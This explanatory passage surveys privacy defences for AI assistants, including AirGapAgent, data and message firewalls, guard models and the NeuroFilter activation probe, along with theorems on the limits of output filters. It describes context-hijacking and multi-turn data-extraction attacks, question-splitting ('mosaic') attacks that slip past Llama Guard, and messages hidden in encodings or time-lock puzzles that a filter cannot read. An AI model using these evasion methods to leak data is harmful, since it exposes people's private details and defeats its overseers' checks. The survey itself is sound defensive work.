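Instead of having a critic check a draft after the main model has read everything, a system can remove information before the main model sees it. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant in which one model selects the data that a task needs and a second model, which sees only that selection, communicates with the outside party. When Ana asks the assistant to book a restaurant, the first model might pass on her name, phone number and nut allergy. The second model then can't disclose her epilepsy, however persuasively the restaurant's system asks about it, because it never received that information.

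This design targets an attack called context hijacking, in which the outside party invents circumstances that would make a disclosure seem appropriate. Contextual judgement is vulnerable to this attack because disclosing a diagnosis, unlike revealing a password to a stranger, is appropriate in some settings. The attacker only has to make the model believe that it is in one of them.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic profiles and tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. The outside party asked one question about one personal detail. An ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4 per cent of the private details when asked plainly, but only 45.2 per cent under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97.2 per cent when asked plainly and 96.7 per cent under attack. But under attack it also shared fewer of the details the task needed, 87.3 per cent compared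 with 98.2 per cent for the ordinary assistant. With GPT-4, the attack reduced AirGapAgent's protection from 97.0 to 86.8 per cent.

The models are old, but the design doesn't depend on them. Its main weakness is that it can only pass a detail in full or withhold it. An assistant planning a trip may need the general area where Ana lives and the times she is free, but the travel company doesn't need her street address or the reason she is busy on Thursday.

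Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, therefore make the details vaguer. Their data firewall turns a home address into a region and an exact age into "adult" before the assistant reads them. It follows written rules for each kind of task and never sees the outside party's messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a filter on the assistant's output would be in a worse position, because the outside party has already influenced the text it inspects.

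In a separate firewall for incoming messages, a model converts each message into a form with fixed fields, such as price per night or room type. Ordinary software then checks every value against the permitted types and discards any that don't match. Names, such as those of hotels, become labels like "hotel_3". A request for Ana's prescription details "for medical compatibility" has no field to go in, so the assistant never reads it. This check doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but it only suits tasks for which most of the vocabulary can be listed in advance.

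The test used 864 attacks in travel planning, property searches and insurance, in which an outside agent tried over several turns to extract private data or manipulate the assistant. The success rate of the privacy attacks fell from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent with GPT-5 and from 72.9 to 16.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. In most of the remaining leaks, the assistant was more specific than the benchmark's reference answer. For example, it named two dangerous sports when the reference answer mentioned only high-risk activities.

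In the travel tests, each firewall helped by itself. GPT-5 leaked in 88.5 per cent of attacks with neither firewall, 29.3 per cent with only the data firewall, 20.7 per cent with only the message firewall and 7.8 per cent with both. So removing persuasion from the incoming messages protected privacy slightly better than removing the private details.

The tests of the three designs differ too much for a ranking, but the table sets out what each one measured.

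| Design | Test | Leakage without and with the design | Task success without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output critic | MemJoin, ordinary requests, six memory systems | 10.5% → 0.1% of answers | 13.6% → 12.0% of content tasks completed |
| AirGapAgent | One hijacking question, Gemini Ultra | 54.8% → 3.3% of private details | 98.2% → 87.3% of needed details shared |
| Two firewalls | Travel planning under attack, GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% of privacy attacks | 96.6% → 95.6% of sub-goals covered |

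Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran their own adaptation of AirGapAgent on two of the travel profiles. It let 67.3 per cent of privacy attacks succeed, compared with 5.5 per cent for the firewalls. The comparison somewhat favours the firewalls, because the team had derived their rules from conversations with those two profiles. On profiles not used to derive the rules, however, the firewalls still let only 9.1 per cent of attacks succeed. AirGapAgent's poor result may be due more to the task description it received, which covered activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, and was so broad that almost anything about a person was relevant.

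Restricting the input keeps the withheld information from leaking by any route, including tool calls that bypass the final check. However, it fails when the model needs a fact it shouldn't repeat. An assistant that finds Ana a free afternoon may have to read a calendar full of medical appointments. A vaguer calendar ("busy on Thursday") solves this problem, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. A critic lets the model use the full calendar and removes the medical details from what it writes. The two methods fail in different ways, so a developer handling health records would have good reason to use both.

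### Who supplies the permitted scope

All these designs need a statement of what the recipient is allowed to learn. In MemJoin, the benchmark's annotations provide this statement for every task, but real requests don't come with one.

The online shop from the earlier examples could write its own rule that customers may see their own orders and contact details but nothing about other customers. This works because the shop's assistant has only a few kinds of recipient and task. Ana's assistant, however, writes to doctors, managers, landlords and relatives, and no developer has written a rule for each.

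AirGapAgent takes the scope of disclosure from the user's request, so its protection depends on how people phrase the request. When given a full description of the task, it withheld 96.8 per cent of private details if the outside party asked plainly. When given only the general area, such as "health" or "recommendations", it withheld 68.6 per cent. For a flu vaccination appointment, protection fell from 99.7 to 56.7 per cent. Many real requests are closer to the general description than to the full one.

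Another model can supply missing norms, but they may be odd. Gemini Ultra labelled which details were appropriate to share in the AirGapAgent tests. It labelled an applicant's holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter, with the justification that an employer has to plan shifts. The instruction for these labels specified a US English speaker in North America, so the labels may not suit anyone else.

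Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive the rules from examples of harmless and hostile conversations. They warn that such examples record what people did, which those people may not endorse on reflection. If most customers give their date of birth because a form asks for it, rules learned from those conversations will allow that disclosure. The firewalls also make each detail vaguer separately, so outsiders may still identify someone by combining several vague details.

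When the scope is unclear, the assistant can ask the user. Bagdasarian and colleagues propose this for requests that fall outside the selected data, such as a doctor's unexpected question about lifestyle. Asking seems the right solution for rare and serious cases, but users who are asked ten times a day will probably approve requests without reading them.

Asking the user also doesn't help when the information is about someone else. If Ana's brother tells his assistant to explain to the family why she missed a birthday, he can approve a message that mentions her epilepsy. Ana might not approve, but she isn't part of the conversation and can't object.

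### Guard models that block too much

Many developers use a ready-made guard model, which labels text as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard models include privacy in that list, but they come with a general definition of a privacy violation that doesn't specify what a particular recipient may learn.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited three guard models on sentences from the web. On a set of 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters for training data, each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Privacy accounted for 33.9 per cent of Llama Guard 3's flags, so it flagged at most about 3,700 sentences for privacy, or 1.4 per cent of the set. Neither percentage measures privacy over-blocking, because the audit doesn't establish how many of those flags were wrong.

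The other figure is that human annotators would keep 91.3 per cent of the content that guard models flagged. It covers every category of harm, from sexual content to weapons, and comes from two linguistics students who read 500 sentences. The team deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also answered a different question, which was whether to remove a document from a collection. Someone could reasonably keep a web page and still not want an assistant to read out the phone number on it.

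The audit is better evidence that mistakes are uneven across groups of people. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38.1 per cent of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 21.5 per cent for cisgender people. The rates were 30.1 per cent for women and 19.4 per cent for men. Stranisci and colleagues don't separate privacy from the other categories in these figures, but a developer who installs such a model for privacy will also have text flagged under the other categories unless they switch those off.

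A direct test of contextual privacy produced much worse results. In an insurance scenario, the NeuroFilter team gave the Llama Guard 4 model written rules about which details each person could request. It flagged every hostile prompt, but also 75.7 per cent of the harmless ones. In longer conversations it flagged all the harmless ones and only 35 per cent of the hostile ones, which is worse than flagging at random. This is probably because a legitimate insurance agent asks openly for policy details, while an attacker asks indirectly. The model seems to have flagged mentions of personal data, which are hard to avoid in an insurance conversation.

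Custom rules can go wrong in the same way. The NeuroFilter team adapted apparently an earlier version of Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewalls to this scenario. The firewalls stopped all but 2.5 per cent of the attacks, but they also removed details that honest requests needed, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 100 per cent to zero. Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported almost no loss of usefulness, but they derived their rules with a different model and for different tasks, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for another model or task.

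### Whether model judges agree with people

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had 13 language models and 677 survey participants rate texts from a set of 250, including emails, reviews and posts about mental health, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The participants agreed little with one another. The models' ratings matched the average human rating fairly well, but matched individuals' ratings much less well.

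This is less impressive than it sounds, because almost anyone agrees better with an average than with another individual. Suppose each person's rating consists of a shared opinion and a personal quirk of equal variance. The correlation between two people is then 0.5. Averaging many people cancels the quirks, so the correlation between one person and that average is higher, at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. A model that behaved like one more participant would therefore match the average better than participants match each other.

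The disagreement between people matters more for a filter. A judge that reproduces the average opinion will hide too little for someone who could lose a job over their epilepsy, and too much for someone who writes about it publicly. Survey participants also rated how sensitive a text was, without being told who would receive it. Ana's diagnosis would get the same score in both of her messages, so a model's agreement with people on this scale doesn't show that it can distinguish the two messages.

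Agreement between models can be misleading too. MemJoin reports that in 100 per cent of cases, at least two of its three judges agreed on whether an answer made a complete disclosure. With three judges and a yes-or-no question, at least two must always agree. The 99.1 per cent agreement on a five-level scale is more informative, but all three judges were language models and could share the same mistakes. People have not yet graded the answers systematically.

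### Detecting intent inside the model

NeuroFilter acts before there is a reply to judge. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. NeuroFilter takes the list $a$ from one layer of the model and calculates a score

$$s = \langle a, w \rangle$$

by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The developer learns the weights $w$ from examples of harmless prompts and prompts that seek forbidden details. If the score reaches a threshold, the system refuses and the model writes nothing.

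For conversations, NeuroFilter measures how far each turn moves the activations in the suspicious direction and adds up the movements. If $a_t$ is the list after turn $t$ and $a_0$ is the starting point, the total is

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \langle a_k - a_{k-1},\, w \rangle = \langle a_t - a_0,\, w \rangle$$

Three turns that contribute 0.3 each would together exceed a threshold of 0.8, though none would alone. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the conversation started and where it is now.

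In the insurance scenario, this method flagged every hostile prompt and no harmless ones, and it flagged every hostile conversation within three turns. It added about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with roughly 380 milliseconds for Llama Guard and 2.8 seconds for the firewalls. The team paired 80 prompts with 200 customer profiles and kept any pair from appearing in both the training and the test data, but the same prompt could still appear in both with different profiles. If so, the method may partly have recognised prompts it had already seen, which makes its perfect score on single prompts weaker evidence than it seems.

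The weights also don't transfer well. The directions the method learned for insurance and for appointment scheduling were almost perpendicular, so a score trained on one gives practically no information about the other. Accuracy dropped at most layers when the team applied the weights to a further trained version of the same model, and they recommend learning new ones after any such change. A company that rents a model through an API can't use the method because it has no access to the activations. NeuroFilter also detects only hostile intent, so it has nothing to detect when Ana innocently asks her assistant to tell her manager about Thursday.

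## What can be guaranteed in theory

Like any test result, NeuroFilter's perfect score on insurance prompts covers only the prompts its developers tried. A proof can cover every possible text, including attacks nobody has thought of. But proving anything about a filter requires an exact definition of which outputs are forbidden.

### Rules about strings and rules about meaning

The online shop could set its filter to block the string, or sequence of characters, "020 7946 0958". Software can check that rule by reading the reply once. The shop could also require that no reply reveal which customer returned a blood-glucose meter, but whether a reply breaks that rule depends on what its reader learns. "A hospital pharmacist from Eastgate, born in 1971" may identify the customer to a colleague but not to a stranger.

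*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic censorship, which uses rules about strings, from semantic censorship, which uses rules about meaning. A filter can enforce a string rule perfectly and still fail to protect anyone. For example, a reply that spells out a phone number in words obeys a rule against digits. A rule about meaning expresses what the operator wants, but the filter then has to judge meaning correctly every time.

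### Decidable rules and the halting problem

A rule is decidable if some algorithm, however slow, can correctly determine for every text, in a finite number of steps, whether the rule forbids it. The rule about the phone number is decidable.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If an algorithm $H$ could always do this, someone could write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ would stop when given its own text as input. $D$ runs forever if $H$ predicts that $p$ would stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that $p$ would run forever. When $D$ is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever $H$ predicts, so $H$ is wrong and no such algorithm can exist.

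This matters for filters because assistants write programs. A rule might forbid any program that would print Ana Ruiz's phone number when run. For any program $p$, someone can write a longer program that runs $p$ on $p$'s own text with the output hidden, then prints the number. The longer program prints the number if and only if $p$ halts on that input. A filter that classified all such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

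Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that any rule that depends only on the actions a program performs is undecidable, unless it forbids every program or none.

### When a perfect filter exists

The central theorem concerns a model that can emit any finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. Let $B$ be the set of forbidden outputs. A filter $F$ reads a prompt $u$ and a reply $w$, and returns 1 to block the reply or 0 to pass it. The filter is perfect if, for every prompt, it blocks every forbidden reply the model could give and passes every permitted one. The theorem is that a perfect filter exists exactly when $B$ is decidable.

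Half of the proof is short, because if $B$ is decidable, the filter can run the deciding algorithm on each reply and block the forbidden ones.

The other half starts from a perfect filter and uses it to build an algorithm that decides $B$:

1. Take any text $w$. The filter needs a prompt as well as a reply, and it is guaranteed to be right only about replies that the model could give to that prompt.
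2. To find such a prompt, go through all combinations of prompt and random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each, until it writes $w$. The search must end, because the model can emit any string.
3. Call the prompt $\pi(w)$ and give it to the filter together with $w$. The filter's verdict is now guaranteed to be right:

$$w \in B \iff F(\pi(w), w) = 1$$

These steps work for any text, so they decide $B$. If $B$ is undecidable, a perfect filter can't exist. The search in step 2 would be extremely slow, but decidability doesn't depend on running time.

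For an undecidable rule, every filter also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections, and the corrected filter would decide $B$. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Using a language model as the filter doesn't avoid the theorem, because a language model is an algorithm too. Adding randomness doesn't avoid it either, because for an undecidable rule, any filter that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some output. Amer and colleagues also prove that when infinitely many outputs are forbidden, no single algorithm can examine any given filter's code and determine whether that filter blocks them all. So no automatic test can work for every filter, though a regulator can still prove that particular filters are safe.

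### What the theorem leaves open

Every commercial assistant limits the length of its replies, so the theorem, which assumes a model can emit any string, doesn't strictly apply. With a length limit, the number of possible replies is finite, and a perfect filter could look each one up in a table. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the table would need about $10^{5000}$ entries. For a rule about meaning, the length limit therefore removes the proof that a perfect filter is impossible but doesn't provide a practical way to build one. A filter can, however, check a list of banned phrases exactly for replies of any length, in a number of steps proportional to that length.

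The theorem also gives no minimum for the average error, because a filter's infinitely many mistakes may all be on strings that no assistant would write. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution of outputs, some finite set covers, for example, 99.9 per cent of them. A filter that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of outputs. Someone still has to work out which members of the set are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can do this for every finite set.

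A low average error doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses prompts carefully. If a share $\alpha$ of uses come from an attacker who succeeds with probability $\sigma$ and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in five succeeds and each success costs someone £500, the expected loss is at least 10p per use, or £100,000 over a million uses, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

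For personal data, the biggest gap in the theory is that nobody has shown the relevant rules to be undecidable. Amer and colleagues' examples are false statements of arithmetic, programs judged by what they do, and messages to an imaginary recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The rule "never reveal who this is" becomes decidable given a fixed table of a city's residents and a fixed way to extract traits from a sentence, because software could count how many residents fit and block the reply if there are too few. A shop running the filter can't enforce this rule because it doesn't have the table and doesn't know what else the reader knows. A proof about the limits of algorithms has little bearing on that missing information.

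### Text that only the recipient can decode

*LLM Censorship* contains a second argument, which does apply to replies of limited length. Suppose Ana's colleague has agreed with a friend that "The weather is fine" means "Ana has epilepsy". Under a rule about meaning, sending the friend that sentence is as harmful as sending the diagnosis, but to anyone else it is a remark about the weather. A filter that checks only the reply can't determine which codes the recipient knows.

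Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter that must never let forbidden content through has to either block every reply or permit every reply. For any permitted reply and any forbidden one, there is a reversible code that converts the forbidden reply into the permitted one, and the user might know that code. The permitted reply could therefore be an encoded version of the forbidden one, so the filter has to block it, and the same reasoning applies to every other reply.

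This doesn't contradict the table of permitted replies, because the forbidden outputs in Amer and colleagues' model are a fixed set of strings. Glukhov and colleagues' rule instead depends on what the recipient can decode, and a table of strings doesn't include that information.

The theorem assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. In 2023 models often made mistakes at such tasks, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a model with access to a code interpreter, which runs programs, may do them reliably. The theorem also treats every reply that might be a coded secret as if it were one, which is more questionable. A filter could read the prompt as well as the reply, and the user may have explained the code there. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover such filters.

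The argument matters only for a persistent user. It doesn't apply to an accidental leak, such as the stray phone number in the shop's reply, because nobody is using a code.

Limiting the assistant to a small set of approved templates, such as "Your parcel will arrive on [date]", comes much closer to a guarantee. The developer can check every template in advance, and ordinary software can fill in the date from the customer's own order. The choice of template can still convey a little information. With eight templates, this is at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per reply, not counting the filled-in fields. Glukhov and colleagues point out that even with only two permitted replies, a series of replies can convey any text one bit at a time if the model cooperates. Templates would suit a parcel service but would make a general assistant nearly useless.

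### Harmless answers that combine

A user can also get forbidden information from several permitted answers. Imagine a company with 400 employees and an assistant that answers staff questions. Someone has made an anonymous complaint about a manager, and the assistant must never reveal who it was. The manager asks three questions in separate chats and learns that:

- the complaint came from the accounts department, which has 12 people
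- the person who complained works part-time, like 80 others in the company
- the only part-time employee in accounts is Leila Haddad

Each of the first two answers fits at least a dozen people, and the third is routine information that a colleague might need to arrange a meeting. Together, they identify Leila as the person who complained. The Eastgate pharmacist was also identified by a combination of details, but here the details are spread across several replies.

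A filter that checks each answer separately finds nothing to block. A filter that stores the whole conversation would need to link the three chats, and it would still fail if the manager already knew Leila's working hours. Glukhov and colleagues call such attacks Mosaic Prompts. Their own examples are harmless pieces of software that combine into a malicious program.

The attack works only if the user knows which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, and only if the answers contain something new. An assistant that prints the alphabet hasn't revealed a secret, even though any secret can be spelled with those letters. For personal data, the first condition is often easy to meet, since combining a department with working hours takes no expertise.

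### Measuring leakage by changes in belief

If permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, labelling each answer "safe" or "unsafe" misses part of the risk. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how far the answers move an observer towards the secret. If the observer gives the true answer a probability of $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

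$$L = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the true answer has become in the observer's mind. Multiplying by $p_1$ gives more weight to cases where the observer ends up fairly sure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with logarithms to base 2 the first has a leakage of 2.85 and the second only 0.03. The second should be much lower, because an observer who gives the true answer a probability of 0.009 still knows almost nothing.

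In Leila's case, suppose the manager at first suspects all 400 employees equally, and knows everyone's department but nobody's working hours.

| Latest answer | Manager's belief that Leila complained | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0 |
| The complaint came from accounts | 8.3% | 0.42 |
| The person works part-time | 8.3% | 0.42 |
| Leila is the only part-timer in accounts | 100% | 8.64 |

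The second answer leaks nothing until the manager also has the third, and the third would have leaked nothing if the manager had asked that question first. How much an answer leaks therefore depends on what the reader already knows, so no filter can calculate it from the text alone.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small attacking model split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to a larger model with a Llama Guard filter on its input and output, and combined the answers. They compared this with a jailbreak, which tries to get a forbidden answer directly. With Llama-8B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked an average of 0.59, compared with 0.28 for the jailbreak, and triggered the filter less often. Splitting leaked significantly more in three of the four comparisons. The experiment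 didn't involve personal data, but it shows that a model can find useful sub-questions without a person planning them.

The measure has a flaw when applied to privacy, because it counts only movement towards the true answer. If the manager wrongly concludes that Leila complained, the measure records almost no leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues explicitly accept this outcome. Misleading an attacker is a success when the goal is to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but a false accusation may be as bad for Leila as a true one.

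### The cost of limiting leakage

The same paper describes a filter that can guarantee a limit on leakage. It delivers the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank reply. If the most that any single answer could leak on average is $L_{\max}$ and the developer allows an average of $\varepsilon$ per question, the filter needs

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

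Suppose the worst case is a manager who already has the first two answers. The third raises the manager's belief from 1 in 12 to certainty, so it leaks $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits. To keep the average leak to 0.1 bits, the filter can answer only about one question in 36. A colleague with an innocent reason to ask who works part-time in accounts also gets a blank reply about 35 times in 36. If blank replies are worth nothing, the filter reduces the assistant's usefulness by the same factor $t$ as the average leak.

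The guarantee also weakens with repetition. For $k$ questions it is at most $k\varepsilon$, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another in certain ways. A manager who asked the third question 36 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. The company therefore has to limit how many questions each person can ask in total and recognise when one person is using several accounts.

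Glukhov and colleagues prove that every filter with such a guarantee involves some trade-off, but its severity depends on how much the honest user's question overlaps with the attacker's. The shop example has almost no overlap, because one customer's delivery date reveals nothing about another customer's phone number. In the example of Leila's company, the same staffing information is useful to both the honest user and the attacker. A developer could use the degree of overlap to decide which kinds of question need strict limits. The exact formula is harder to use, because nobody knows what every possible observer already believes.

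### Filters that would take too long to run

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect output filter can exist and still be too slow to use. For every model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. Yet no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

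The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the creator picks two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and publishes $n$ and a starting number $r$. The solution is

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which means squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. The exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, and $2^4 = 16$. A real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits and a huge $t$. Cryptographers assume that anyone without the primes has to do all the squarings in order, and that extra processors wouldn't help much.

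A language model chooses its words partly at random. The second model replaces those random choices with numbers that look random but contain a puzzle whose solution unlocks a harmful message. The text reads like the first model's. A filter could find the message by solving the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues make $t$ so large that no efficient filter can solve it.

Their main theorem uses the same idea against input filters. The proof constructs prompts that hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle, which the model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. Developers often put small, fast filters in front of large models, but the proof also requires a model that looks for such puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them.

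Ball and colleagues admit that these models are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million by attacking programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

That conclusion is too strong for personal data. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge, and a listed phone number is easy to find. Their theorem on outputs also counts a text as harmful even if no reader could ever decode its message, whereas a privacy leak needs someone who can read it. An accomplice who shared a secret key with the model could read hidden text at once, but only if someone had built or altered the model to smuggle data out. An intelligence agency could reasonably worry about that, but the shop's assistant leaked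 a phone number because it fetched the wrong record.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The puzzles, like the widely used RSA encryption system, depend on nobody being able to recover $p$ and $q$ from $n$. This assumption came under scrutiny in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

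Outside experts disagree about which cryptographic systems the weaknesses affect. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a different system from RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be fine for now. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the view that RSA is unaffected. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the finding and told people to assume that it covers both RSA and elliptic curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, argues that the agency's public wording doesn't settle the question.

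No published result has broken the puzzles, so Ball and colleagues' theorems still stand, though with less certainty than when they wrote. A large quantum computer would break this type of puzzle. Newer puzzles rely on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers expect that problem to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Valsorda describes a separate recent result on lattices as completely theoretical. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem on input filters also works with lattice puzzles.

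Breaking the puzzles would remove one proof that filtering can be too slow, but it would not provide a working filter. Some of the other results would still hold. For example, the proof for input filters needs no cryptographic assumption when the model and the attacker share a secret key as long as the hidden prompt.

### Keeping information out of the context

Access control, which limits what each user or program can read, offers a simpler guarantee. A model's reply depends on its parameters $\theta$, its context $c$ (everything it reads for this reply) and its random choices $r$:

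$$y = M_\theta(c, r)$$

If nothing that determines the reply depends on a secret $x$, then changing $x$ can't change the reply, so no prompt can extract it. This guarantee doesn't require the model to behave well or the filter to recognise anything.

If ordinary software had searched the shop's database by the logged-in customer's account number instead of by surname, the second record would never have entered the context, and the assistant couldn't have copied the phone number from it.

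The condition can fail in two ways. The phone number may have been on a web page in the training data, in which case $\theta$ depends on it and the model may reproduce it. Or the context may contain something related to the secret. An assistant that can't read Ana's diagnosis but can read her prescriptions may infer that she has epilepsy. The model could also produce a stranger's number by chance, as perhaps happened to Fernando. That reply would reveal nothing from the database, but he would still get calls.

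Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating output control as a computer security problem, and adapt older access-control systems to language models. Each user, model, tool and file has a security level, and fixed rules determine where information may flow. Their version mainly prevents unauthorised changes, but they note that others can adapt it for confidentiality. The classic Bell–LaPadula rules protect confidentiality by forbidding a program to read anything above its level or write to anything below it. Without the ban on writing to lower levels, an assistant that could read Ana's medical letters could copy them into an email to her manager.

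Applied strictly, these rules would also stop the assistant from telling the manager that Ana will be away on Thursday, because it has read the letters. A filter could make a narrow exception by allowing only the template "Ana will be away on [date]", with software checking that the field contains a date. The guarantee then comes from how little information the template can carry. AirGapAgent has no such guarantee, because a model chooses what to pass on and may choose wrongly.

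Similar rules can control an assistant's actions. Amer and colleagues prove that software that monitors a running program can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it detects every action and can stop each one in time. A company could use such software to block every email to an outside address without predicting what the assistant will do or evaluating what it writes. If the rule instead bans sending certain content, the software has to evaluate the text and has the same limits as an output filter.

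Access control also depends on someone setting the permissions correctly, and it does little to prevent answers from revealing more together than they do separately. In Leila's company, the manager may have been entitled to ask each of the three questions.
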